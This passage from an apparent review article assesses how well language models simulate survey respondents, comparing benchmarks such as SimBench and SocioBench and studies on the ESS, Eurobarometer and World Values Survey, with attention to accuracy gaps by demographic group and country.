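| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 0.023* | 0.232 | 0.130* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

\* At least 40% of the replies were unusable.

Asking models for the probability of each answer, instead of a single choice, reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between their answers and those in the World Values Survey (WVS) from between 0.23 and 0.38 to about 0.04. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, 85% of whose replies were unusable. The divergence probably fell because a model forced to choose picks the same typical answer for similar people, so the pooled answers concentrate on a few options. When it gives probabilities, every profile also adds some weight to the less common options.

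Llama-3.1-8B was the worst of the four models at predicting individuals' answers on the GSS, but its single answers came closest to the distribution of people's answers on both surveys. A model can match that distribution more closely when its mistakes are more varied.

A JSD of 0.04 is hard to interpret. In the five-option example from the section on scoring, a guess that gives every option an equal share also scores 0.04. Chen and colleagues compare the models with simple baselines on individual accuracy but not on JSD. The answer shares from half of the WVS respondents would match those from the other half almost perfectly, with a JSD close to 0.

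The WVS figures also pool 63 countries, so an overestimate in one country can offset an underestimate in another. When the researchers weighted each group by its share of the survey population to check whether their sampling had distorted the result, Sonnet's JSD changed only from 0.0371 to 0.0373.

### SimBench

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues tell the model that it is a group of people with shared characteristics and ask what percentage of the group would choose each option, rather than having it answer as individual respondents.

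The overall score averages results on two sets of test cases. In the first, models predict the answers of everyone who took part in a survey, such as American workers on the job platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. This set has 7,167 questions, up to 500 from each of the 20 datasets. In the second, models predict the answers of a group with one specified trait, such as an age range. This set has 6,343 cases from five large surveys, including the ISSP and the ESS. Most models do somewhat worse on these specific groups (see the next section).

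Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80 out of 100, which means it closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the human distribution. On average, 19% of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match people's answers, compared with 35% for the uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. All 45 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher.

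The average covers very different tasks. The leading models did best on ordinary opinion surveys, with scores of up to about 60 on OpinionQA. They did worse at predicting how people choose between gambles or resolve moral dilemmas. On conspiracy beliefs, manipulative personality traits and the funniness of jokes, they often did worse than a guess that every answer is equally common. The overall score may therefore understate how well the models reproduce answers to social surveys.

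Larger models generally scored higher. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 series, the score rose from −12.0 with 3 billion parameters to 6.4 with 7 billion, 20.8 with 14 billion, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning each doubling in size adds about the same number of points. However, the Qwen2.5 models gained less per doubling above 14 billion parameters, and Gemma-3-27B did no better than Gemma-3-12B.

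More reasoning did little to improve SimBench scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering, and o4-mini's rose only from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation leads models to predict that people are more rational than they are. Broad knowledge seems to matter more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many fields, but at only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics.

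### Instruction tuning and disagreement

Companies first train a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the benefit of this extra training depended on how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement with normalised entropy:

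normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ ÷ ln K

Here pₖ is again the share of people who chose option k. The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all K options are equally popular.

Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8, tuning lowered the score. Shares of 90, 8, 1 and 1% have an entropy of 0.28, so tuning should raise the score. The example with shares of 10, 35, 25, 20 and 10% has an entropy of 0.93, so tuning should lower it. Many attitude questions divide people about as much as this example.

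The researchers attribute this to the different goals of the two kinds of training. A base model is penalized heavily for giving almost no probability to something people write, so it learns to cover the whole range. Training on preferences rewards the single best answer, so the model concentrates on that and neglects the others. In their statistical breakdown, instruction tuning had a positive effect of 6.46, probably from following instructions better, and a negative effect of 1.74 from making the predictions less varied.

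Some of the difference between the base and tuned models may come from how their answers were collected rather than from their training. Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from their token probabilities but had the tuned models write out percentages. This was reasonable, since the tuned models scored far worse on token probabilities, often below zero.

### What a country's name adds

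For surveys such as the ISSP, SimBench's general test cases pool the respondents from all countries. A model could score well on them without reproducing the differences between countries, which interest comparative researchers most.

Wang tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on the European Social Survey. Each model answered 42 questions as 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. For each question, Wang correlated the model's 30 country averages with the real ones. The real averages were very stable, with a median correlation of 0.98 between two random halves of the human respondents.

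With the full profile of 20 traits, the median correlation over the 42 questions was 0.44 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. Qwen reached 0.82 on trust in the police and about 0.80 on trust in parliament and the legal system, but its correlation was negative on 11 questions, meaning it tended to rank the countries in reverse. Its lowest correlation, −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Pooling all questions and countries into one correlation gives 0.82, but this mainly reflects differences between the questions.

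Wang then varied the profile given to Qwen to find out where the correlation came from. With only sex, age and year of birth, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone also gave 0.52. These changes are far larger than the 0.06 by which a question's correlation typically changed when an identical run was repeated.

Adding more detail to the profiles did not consistently improve the results. Adding political views or socioeconomic traits to the short profile made the country rankings somewhat worse. Household income accounted for nearly all of the socioeconomic effect, and it lowered the correlation even on questions about income. The full profile increased the spread between country averages from 22% to 28% of the real spread, but it did not improve the rankings.

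Wang concludes that the model relies on a "country-level assumption", a general expectation about a country that it does not correct when given details about a respondent. The assumption could come from published survey results, from what people write about the country, or from stereotypes. The experiments cannot distinguish between these sources, because all would move the answers in the same direction when the country's name appears.

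In the wrong-country test, Wang checked whether the particular name mattered by giving every respondent the name of another country and leaving the rest of the profile unchanged. On the 29 questions where a higher number means more of what the question asks about, the median correlation, measured against the respondents' real countries, was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. A wrong name gave a worse result than no name, which means that the model was using the name.

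However, Wang found that the answers correlated barely more strongly with the named country's real averages than with those of the respondents' own country (median difference 0.012, 95% confidence interval −0.068 to 0.122). If the name alone determined the answers, this difference should have been much larger. Other details in the profile probably still pointed to the real country. The name thus largely determines the answers when the profile is short, but other details also affect them when it is long.

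### Why some rankings came out backwards

Ten of the 11 reversed rankings were on questions where 1 means the strongest agreement and 5 the strongest disagreement. Without labels on the scale, a model can correctly predict that people in one country are more accepting of gay people but still place that country at the wrong end of the ranking, because it treats a higher number as more acceptance.

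To test this explanation, Wang ran 22 of the questions with and without the country's name, and with and without words describing the two ends of the scale. When the scale had only numbers, adding the country's name improved the rankings on questions with ordinary scales and worsened them on questions with reversed ones. When the ends were described in words, adding the name improved the rankings on every question with an ordinary scale and on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison. Llama showed the same pattern.

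Labeling the ends of the answer scale in words raised Qwen's median correlation on the 22 questions from 0.32, in a run with numbers alone, to 0.65. Much of the model's apparent lack of knowledge about the countries was therefore due to misinterpretation of the scale.

Scale confusion does not explain the poor WVS results of Chen and colleagues, whose questions gave the meaning of both ends.

The direction of the scale accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in correlations between questions. Wang suggests that the rest may depend on how much people write about a topic. A lot has been published about how much people in different countries trust their institutions and how satisfied they are with life, but less about how safe they feel walking alone after dark. Wang proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

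### Individuals and neighbouring countries

The simulated answers matched differences between countries moderately well, but not differences between people within a country. In all four combinations of model and prompt, the median correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was at most 0.028. A linear regression on age, sex, years of education, household income and left–right position reached 0.210, so these traits do help predict people's answers. Wang repeated a run and found that 95% of the variation the model had produced between people in the same country was random.

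Putting the ends of the scale in words helped here too, raising the median on the 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079, which is still much lower than the regression's.

Accuracy on a country's average answers did not predict accuracy on its individual respondents. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between the two was −0.21 (90% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.10), so a researcher can't use accuracy on averages to choose the countries where simulated individuals will be reliable.

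Qwen's average answers were also too high in all 30 countries, by between 0.36 and 1.40 scale points. This is the shared error b from the start of the section, which adding respondents cannot remove. It is part of the reason Lin's concordance had a median of 0.036, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary correlation.

Wang also tried a method with no language model, which estimates a country's average from the real averages of the other countries in its region:

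| | Median correlation | Median error, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, full profile | 0.44 | 0.180 |
| Average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 | 0.056 |
| Region and GDP per person | 0.62 | 0.052 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the model's typical error is 1.8 points and the neighbours' is about 0.6. The neighbours' levels were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. Their advantage in ranking is much less certain, because Qwen scored 0.52 with only the country's name, and the difference from the neighbours' 0.55 is within the noise. Qwen scored 0.65 with labelled scales, but on a different set of questions.

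The neighbour method needs survey data from neighbouring countries. Researchers who want to add one country to a cross-national survey already have such data. Where no such data exist, Wang accepts using the model for exploratory rankings on topics where it has done well before.

### Four newer models in the European Union

Wang's models were small and fairly old, so larger ones might do better. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) tested four newer models on a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of attitudes to artificial intelligence in all 27 EU member states. The Eurobarometer is the European Commission's regular opinion survey. The models answered 18 questions in the role of real respondents aged 18 to 65 who had not retired. One analysis covered 10,935 respondents and the others covered 12,583.

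The researchers averaged the answers into three indices, each on a scale from 1 to 4: general views of AI, its expected effects on working life, and attitudes to specific uses at work, such as recruitment and monitoring. The table shows the correlation between the 27 countries' real and simulated averages.

| | General views | Effects on work | Specific uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
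| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Claude and Gemini reproduced much of the difference between countries on all three indices, while GPT-4.1 mini and Grok missed most of it on specific uses. Again, a model could rank countries well and still get the level of their answers wrong. On specific uses, all four models underestimated how favourable people were to AI, by 0.26 to 0.69 points, even Claude, which had a correlation of 0.65.

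These models also predicted individuals much better than Wang's models did. Simulated indices correlated with real ones at 0.29 to 0.40, although statistical models trained on other respondents' answers reached 0.46 to 0.54.

The model that best predicted individuals again did not produce the most realistic population. On general views, Claude had the highest individual correlation of the four language models (0.40), but its answers had only 54% of the spread of human answers. GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.38 and 85% of the human spread, and its EMD was about half of Claude's (0.12 against 0.22 points).

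Statistical models have the same problem for a reason that D'Ecclesiis and colleagues express with the law of total variance:

variance of answers = variance between types of people + average variance within each type

A method that predicts the average answer for each type of person captures only the first term. If it predicts these averages perfectly, the ratio of its spread to the human spread equals its correlation with people's answers. The random forest came close to this, with a correlation of 0.52 and 48% of the human spread. Methods other than language models can therefore also produce predictions that vary too little.

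### Four models on the World Values Survey

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested models beyond Europe in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 WVS questions for 13 countries, including Jordan, Kenya, China and the United States. The prompts were in the same languages as the interviews, seven in total.

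The researchers compared four prompts. The first contained only the question, in the local language. The second added that the user came from the country, the third told the model to answer as if it came from there, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer. The researchers measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the distribution of answers in the country. They compared this with the distance for the answer the model gave in English with no country named. The next table gives the results for the fourth prompt.

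| | Distance without a country | Distance with a prediction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.270 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.291 | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.283 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.293 | 6% |

Asking for a prediction worked better than role-play for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen3. For Claude, the two worked equally well. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, partly because it often refused. Changing only the language moved Gemini's answers slightly closer to the human ones and those of the other three models slightly further away.

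Judging by the number of replies, each model gave one answer per question, country and prompt, so its distance from the human distribution cannot be zero where people disagree. In the five-option example, even the best single answer, option 3, has a normalised EMD of 0.24 from the human distribution. GPT-5.4's 0.270 may therefore be close to the lowest possible distance or well above it, depending on how divided people were on the 101 questions.

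### Why the results differ

The three studies of countries differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Wang | D'Ecclesiis and colleagues | Wedgwood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | ESS round 11 | Eurobarometer, 2024 | WVS wave 7 |
| Countries | 30 | 27 | 13 |
| Questions | 42, scored separately | 18, averaged into three indices | 101, scored separately |
| Profile | From the country alone to 20 traits | Long, with political attitudes and use of AI at work | Country alone |
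| Simulated people per country | 685 | More than 400 on average | One answer per question |
| Score | Correlation of country averages | Correlation of country averages | Distance to the answer distribution |

Claude's 0.70 on the Eurobarometer does not show that newer models have more accurate information about countries than Qwen 2.5-7B, which reached 0.52 when given the country's name. An index of several questions is less noisy than one question. The Eurobarometer profiles also include trust in institutions and views of the European Union, which differ between countries and help to predict attitudes to AI, so the simulated countries could differ simply because the real respondents' profiles did. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues did not check this by removing the country's name, or compare the models with an average of neighbouring countries.

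The same features may explain the higher individual correlations. In addition, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues calculated them across respondents from all countries, so they also reflect differences between countries, while Wang calculated them only within countries.

The studies' results also differ on role-play. Qwen 2.5-7B ranked Wang's countries equally well in the first and third person, with a median correlation of 0.44 for both. Wedgwood and colleagues instructed the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure. In role-play, this instruction could have shifted a model's answers towards its default, whereas the question about someone else made it clearer whose view to give.

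Trust in institutions was among the topics models predicted best in Wang's test, but among those they predicted worst in the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, where they did best on religion. The choice of countries may explain part of this difference, since Wang's European sample did not include India or China. When GPT-5.4 predicted how people would answer, it greatly overestimated how much people in India trust institutions, relative to the world average, and missed the unusually high trust in China.

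## How much does accuracy differ by sex, age and other traits?

In SocioBench, models are about half a percentage point more accurate for women than for men, averaged over the ten topics. Differences between age groups reach about three points on some topics but follow no consistent pattern. SimBench shows a bigger effect for religion. These figures are hard to interpret because part of any accuracy gap comes from differences between the people surveyed rather than from the model.

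### How to read an accuracy gap

A predictor can be more accurate for one group than another only because people in that group agree with each other more. Suppose a question has four options. In one group, 70% of people choose the first option and 10% choose each of the others. In another group, 40% choose the first option and 20% choose each of the others. A predictor that always gives the most common answer is right for 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, a gap of 30 points, even though it has the same information about both groups.

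Detailed profiles reduce this problem only a little. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) studied 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. The profiles, which included personal values, explained only about 19% of the variation in people's answers to 15 attitude questions. Beyond what the profile explains, a model can do little better than pick a common answer, which is right more often in groups whose members answer alike.

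The remedy is to compare each group's score with its own baseline, such as the share of its members who gave the most common answer. Suppose a model is right for 60% of the first group, where the baseline is 70%, and 38% of the second, where the baseline is 40%. The model's score is 22 points higher for the first group, but it is 10 points below the baseline there and only 2 points below it in the second.

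This comparison works less well for models that vary their answers as people do. A model that draws answers from each group's true shares falls 18 points short of the baseline in the first group and 12 points short in the second, whereas JSD would show no gap.

Wang and colleagues report each group's raw accuracy, without group baselines. Such baselines need many respondents, whom SocioBench could take from the rest of the ISSP data. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), which studies Chinese and American surveys, also defines subgroup accuracy as raw accuracy.

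### Small groups and many comparisons

An accuracy gap can also be due to chance. In SocioBench, the standard deviation of accuracy between respondents is about 8 points. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ people and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the 95% margin of error of the gap is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(s₁² ÷ n₁ + s₂² ÷ n₂)

The citizenship sample has 243 women and 257 men, so the margin of error for comparing them is about 1.4 points for one model. It has only 25 Muslims, 14 Hindus and 14 people with no formal education, and the margin for comparing Hindus with everyone else is more than 4 points. Nearly all the Hindus are probably among the sample's 15 people from India, so a low score for Hindus would be hard to distinguish from a low score for India.

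Studies set different minimum group sizes. Jian and colleagues require more than 10 respondents, *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 30, and *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) requires 100. If half of a group chose an answer, the margin of error for that share is about 30 percentage points with 11 people, 18 with 30 and 10 with 100.

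The more gaps researchers test, the more they will find by chance. SocioBench compares women and men on ten topics with seven models, which makes 70 comparisons. Even if there were no real differences, about three or four of these would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These false findings would tend to fall on the same topics, because all seven models simulate the same people. If the women in one sample happen to give unusually common answers, several models will score higher for women on that topic, so agreement between the models is weaker evidence of a real difference than it would be if each model simulated different people.

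A statistically significant gap may still be too small to matter. With all the ISSP respondents in SocioBench's source data, a gap of 0.15 points between women and men would be significant, though it amounts to less than a tenth of a question on a 59-question survey. A small sample, on the other hand, can miss a real gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of one point, a test needs about 1,000 people in each group, four times as many as SocioBench has of each sex on citizenship.

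### Women and men

Wang and colleagues report that models simulate women more accurately than men on citizenship and family. On citizenship, the seven models average 43.04% accuracy for women and 41.87% for men. This 1.17-point difference equals about two-thirds of one question out of 59.

The full results are less consistent. The following table shows the average of the seven models' scores from the appendix and how many models were more accurate for each sex. The seven are four Qwen models, two Llama models and GPT-4o.

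| Topic | Women | Men | Difference in points | Models better for women | Models better for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 34.6% | 33.2% | +1.4 | 7 | 0 |
| Family | 35.5% | 34.1% | +1.4 | 6 | 0 |
| Citizenship | 43.0% | 41.9% | +1.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Social networks | 35.8% | 35.3% | +0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| Role of government | 36.8% | 36.3% | +0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Religion | 39.0% | 38.6% | +0.5 | 6 | 1 |
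| Work | 35.8% | 35.6% | +0.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Health | 34.0% | 34.3% | −0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Social inequality | 33.2% | 33.5% | −0.4 | 1 | 6 |
| National identity | 34.3% | 34.7% | −0.4 | 2 | 4 |

Where the two counts add up to less than seven, the remaining models had equal scores for women and men after rounding. Accuracy averaged over the ten topics is 0.5 points higher for women, but it is higher for men on health, social inequality and national identity.

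The gap also varies between models. On citizenship it is 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, 0.4 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.2 for GPT-4o. The two 2.0-point gaps are larger than the margin of error. But none of the seven would pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests (70). The correction is probably too strict here, because the tests overlap so much.

Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the training data may associate women with clearer patterns of language on certain topics. The women in the samples may instead have agreed with each other slightly more than the men did. A difference of one percentage point in the share giving the most common answer could account for gaps of this size. Baselines for each sex would help to show which explanation is right.

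### Age groups

Wang and colleagues also say that models simulate older people better on the role of government and social networks. They cite a different age group for each topic, with accuracies of 37.52% for people aged 56–65 on the role of government and 37.91% for those aged 66 and over on social networks. The next table shows the seven-model averages for all age groups on these two topics and on family.

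| Age | Role of government | Social networks | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 37.6% | 35.1% | 33.8% |
| 26–35 | 35.8% | 36.2% | 33.1% |
| 36–45 | 35.7% | 35.4% | 34.9% |
| 46–55 | 36.8% | 35.3% | 34.6% |
| 56–65 | 37.5% | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| 66 and over | 36.0% | 37.9% | 36.2% |

On questions about the role of government, models are equally accurate for the youngest group and people aged 56–65, and less accurate for the oldest group, so the results don't support the claim here.

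On social networks, accuracy is 2.8 points higher for the oldest group than for the youngest. But it does not rise steadily with age, because accuracy is lowest for the second-oldest group, aged 56–65.

The oldest group's lead on social networks comes mainly from the Qwen models, which are 3.4 to 5.0 points more accurate for the oldest group than for the youngest. The lead is 2.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-4o is slightly more accurate for the youngest. If older people's greater agreement fully explained the lead, the other models would probably show a similar one. Some of these gaps may also be due to chance. The margin of error for one model is about 2.9 points if the sample has about the same age mix as the citizenship sample, with roughly 45 people in the youngest group and 80 in the oldest.

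Age groups may also answer different questions. On questions about work, Qwen3-8B's accuracy is 39.5% for people aged 66 and over but 34.0% for those aged 56–65. Most people in the older group are retired, so questions about a current job do not apply to them, and the benchmark leaves out answers of "not applicable". Accuracy may therefore be higher for the older group because the remaining questions are easier. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the groups only on questions that both answered.

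The age results for two other topics contain apparent errors. On national identity, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy is between 34.7 and 35.9% in every age group but 34.1% overall, and an average cannot be lower than all of its parts. On health, the four Qwen models' averages and standard deviations for people aged 56–65 are identical to those for Oceania in the continent table. The age comparisons for both topics are unreliable until someone recalculates them.

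### A larger age gap on loneliness

Newer models can still be much less accurate for one age group on questions likely to elicit stereotypes. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) tested three models against a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The profile gave only the country, age group and survey period. The loneliness score is the sum of three answers and ranges from 3 to 9, where higher means lonelier.

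Mistral Small 4 and GPT-5.6 Terra overestimated the average loneliness of people aged 65 and over by about 0.6 to 2.0 points, depending on the country. For people aged 18–34, their estimates were within about half a point of the real average. In France, for example, the older group's real average was 4.06, but Mistral's estimate was 6.02 and Terra's was 5.19. The younger group's real average was 5.05, and Mistral's estimate was 5.09 and Terra's was 5.43. In several countries, the overestimates made older people appear lonelier than younger people, the reverse of what the survey found.

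DeepSeek V4 Flash, by contrast, underestimated loneliness in both age groups in every country. In France, its errors were large but similar for both groups, with averages about 0.7 points too low.

These results compare each group's average with the model's average for that group. Greater disagreement within a group lowers individual accuracy, but it does not automatically increase the error in the average, so a perfect model could score equally well for both groups.

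Still, the human averages are uncertain. The Polish sample has only 98 people aged 65 and over, and after weighting, their average is as precise as one from a random sample of 70. A second survey, which recruited people from online panels, gave an average of 5.74 for young Italians, compared with 5.09 in the main survey. Model errors of about half a point are no larger than some differences between the surveys, but errors of one or two points exceed those differences. The study also covers only one subject, so it does not show that these models are generally worse at simulating older people.

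### Religion, income, education and residence

The broadest evidence on other traits is from SimBench. Hu and colleagues compared the score for a specific group, such as people on low incomes, with the score for the general population on the same question. They used data from the ISSP, the ESS, OpinionQA, the Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro. The table shows the average change in the SimBench score, where 100 is a perfect match.

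| Trait that defines the group | Change in score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 | ±1.6 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 | ±1.3 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 | ±1.2 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 | ±1.2 |
| Urban or rural residence | −3.2 | ±0.8 |
| Employment status | −3.0 | ±0.8 |
| Education | −2.6 | ±1.0 |
| Marital status | −1.8 | ±0.9 |
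| Age | −1.5 | ±0.9 |
| Gender | −1.2 | ±0.7 |

Religious practice clearly has the largest effect. The next three traits are too close together to rank, and so are the last three. All five model versions in this test did worse on specific groups, with average drops ranging from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (3.1 without).

These figures are averages over all the groups that a trait defines, unlike the gaps between women and men in SocioBench. They show that models do poorly on groups defined by religious practice, but not whether they do worse for people who worship every week or for those who never do. They also don't show whether models do worse for rich or poor people, or for people in cities or in the country.

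The drop also depends on how much opinions differ between the groups. Suppose 80% of religious people and 20% of everyone else answer yes to a question, which makes 50% of the whole population. A model that predicts 50% regardless of religion is exactly right for the population but 30 points off for each group. If 52% of women and 48% of men answer yes, a model that predicts 50% regardless of sex is only two points off for each, even though it also makes no distinction between the groups.

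Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed most, so they consider the drops an upper bound. The effect on an ordinary questionnaire would probably be smaller.

Jian and colleagues measured how much real answers to the World Values Survey differ by trait. They compared groups that were alike except for one trait and found the smallest difference for sex (an average JSD of 0.214), followed by age (0.272), income (0.281) and education (0.288). The difference between countries was far larger (0.478). Some of the groups are so small that chance raises all of these figures.

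Sex also has the smallest effect in SimBench, as expected if scores drop more where people's answers differ more. But income lowers the SimBench score three times as much as age does, although people's answers differ by nearly the same amount for both traits. Differences in opinion may therefore not fully explain the drops, though the two studies use different questions and groups.

Hu and colleagues tested only one trait at a time, because groups defined by more than one trait, such as women aged 30–49, were too small. Tan and colleagues also tested pairs of traits, using World Values Survey data from a single country, Singapore, so differences between countries don't affect the comparison. Their data cover 2,012 people, 214 questions and 98 groups defined by one or two of four traits: sex, age, ethnicity and religion.

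Tan and colleagues had models predict each group's most common answer. A perfect predictor would score 100% for every group, however much its members disagree. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. Across the models tested, accuracy was higher for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles. SocioBench claims higher accuracy for women and older people, so neither study supports a general rule about which sex or age group models simulate best.

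The model may be more accurate for Chinese Singaporeans because they are the country's majority, even if it has learned no more about them than about other groups. The most common answer in Singapore will often be theirs too, so a model that gave every group the national answer would tend to do best for them. A fairer baseline would be how often each group's most common answer matches the national one. Majority status does not explain the higher accuracy for Christians, who are a minority in Singapore.

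## How much does accuracy differ between countries, and why?

Language models tend to simulate people from rich Western countries better than people from poorer ones, but the gap depends heavily on the topic. In SocioBench, models are on average 11 points more accurate for Europeans than for Africans on questions about religion, but slightly less accurate for Europeans on questions about social networks. Jian and colleagues compared 59 countries and found low accuracy in Middle Eastern countries such as Iraq, Egypt and Jordan. Researchers often blame a shortage of training text from such places, which fits the evidence, but so do several other explanations.

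### Continents in SocioBench

Wang and colleagues chose religion and social inequality to illustrate the differences between continents. On religion, Llama-3.3-70B matched 31.7% of African respondents' answers and 42.7% of Europeans'. On social inequality, it matched 26.4% and 37.1%, respectively. The differences between continents on both topics were statistically significant for every model in the analysis.

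These topics also have the largest gaps. The next table averages the seven models' scores for nine topics. It leaves out the tenth, national identity, because that breakdown has no African respondents.

| Topic | Africa | Europe | Europe's lead in points | Models better for Europe | Models better for Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 29.9% | 40.5% | +10.6 | 7 | 0 |
| Social inequality | 26.7% | 34.4% | +7.7 | 7 | 0 |
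| Health | 30.3% | 34.9% | +4.6 | 7 | 0 |
| Role of government | 34.3% | 37.6% | +3.3 | 7 | 0 |
| Family* | 33.9% | 36.3% | +2.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Citizenship | 40.8% | 43.0% | +2.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Environment | 32.2% | 34.0% | +1.7 | 5 | 2 |
| Work* | 34.4% | 35.6% | +1.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Social networks | 36.3% | 35.4% | −0.8 | 2 | 5 |

\* These rows each cover six models. The family row leaves out Llama-3.1-8B because its printed score for Europeans (39.3%) is identical to Llama-3.3-70B's and far too high to fit Llama-3.1-8B's overall score of 31.9%. The work row leaves out GPT-4o.

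Accuracy is on average 3.7 points higher for Europeans, but only 2.1 points higher when questions on religion and social inequality are excluded. On questions about social networks, Qwen3-32B is 4.6 points more accurate for Africans.

The African samples are small, and the one for citizenship has only 15 people, all from South Africa. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy has a standard deviation of 7.8 points across these people, so the standard error of their average is 7.8 ÷ √15, or 2.0 points. The margin of error for the gap with Europe is therefore about 4 points, so the 3.3-point gap could be due to sampling error. The gaps of almost 11 points on religion and social inequality are too large to be explained this way. Even if each of those samples covers a single African country, with 17 to 20 people, the margin of error is at most about 4.5 points.

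The standard error only measures how well 15 people represent South Africa, which is a poor proxy for Nigeria or Egypt. The citizenship sample also includes only the United States from North America, Australia from Oceania, and Chile and Venezuela from South America. The models were slightly more accurate in South America (43.7%) than in Europe.

SocioBench gives no baselines by continent, sex or age. South Africans may simply have given more varied answers about religion than Europeans did.

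### An index of how even a model is

Jian and colleagues designed their study to compare countries. They used 160 questions on 11 topics that the World Values Survey asked in all 59 countries. They divided each country's respondents into groups that share two of four traits (sex, age, education and income), such as women aged 18–24. This gave them 2,420 groups, with 34 to 47 per country.

Nine open models received each group's profile in English, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the answer letters. A model's accuracy for a group on a question is 1 − JSD. The researchers averaged this over the questions in a topic, then over the topics, and finally over the groups in a country. Their index of representational equality compares the resulting country scores:

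index = standard deviation of the countries' accuracies ÷ mean of the countries' accuracies

An index of 0 means the model is equally accurate in every country, and higher values mean its accuracy varies more between countries. If a model scores 0.78, 0.74 and 0.70 in three countries, the standard deviation is 0.033 and the mean is 0.74, so the index is 0.044.

The researchers repeated the test with ISSP questions from 2020 to 2023 on the environment, health, gender and national identity. The table shows both sets of results.

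| Model | WVS: accuracy | WVS: index | WVS: best minus worst country | ISSP: accuracy | ISSP: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.140 | 0.737 | 0.0416 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.0286 | 0.096 | 0.652 | 0.0389 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.0430 | 0.108 | 0.640 | 0.0425 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.0451 | 0.135 | 0.632 | 0.0361 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.0363 | 0.101 | 0.578 | 0.0308 |
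| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.0450 | 0.121 | 0.565 | 0.0398 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.0546 | 0.122 | 0.588 | 0.0525 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.0446 | 0.102 | 0.518 | 0.0342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.0526 | 0.111 | 0.470 | 0.0418 |

GLM-4-9B is the most accurate model on the World Values Survey, but ChatGLM3-6B's accuracy varies least between countries. Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent, since Qwen2.5-72B scores worst on the index of this variation in both surveys.

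Differences between countries look small when accuracy is measured as 1 − JSD, because even an uninformed guess scores far above zero. GLM-4-9B's accuracy is about 0.80 in its best country and 0.66 in its worst, but its error, measured by the JSD itself, is about 70% larger in the worst.

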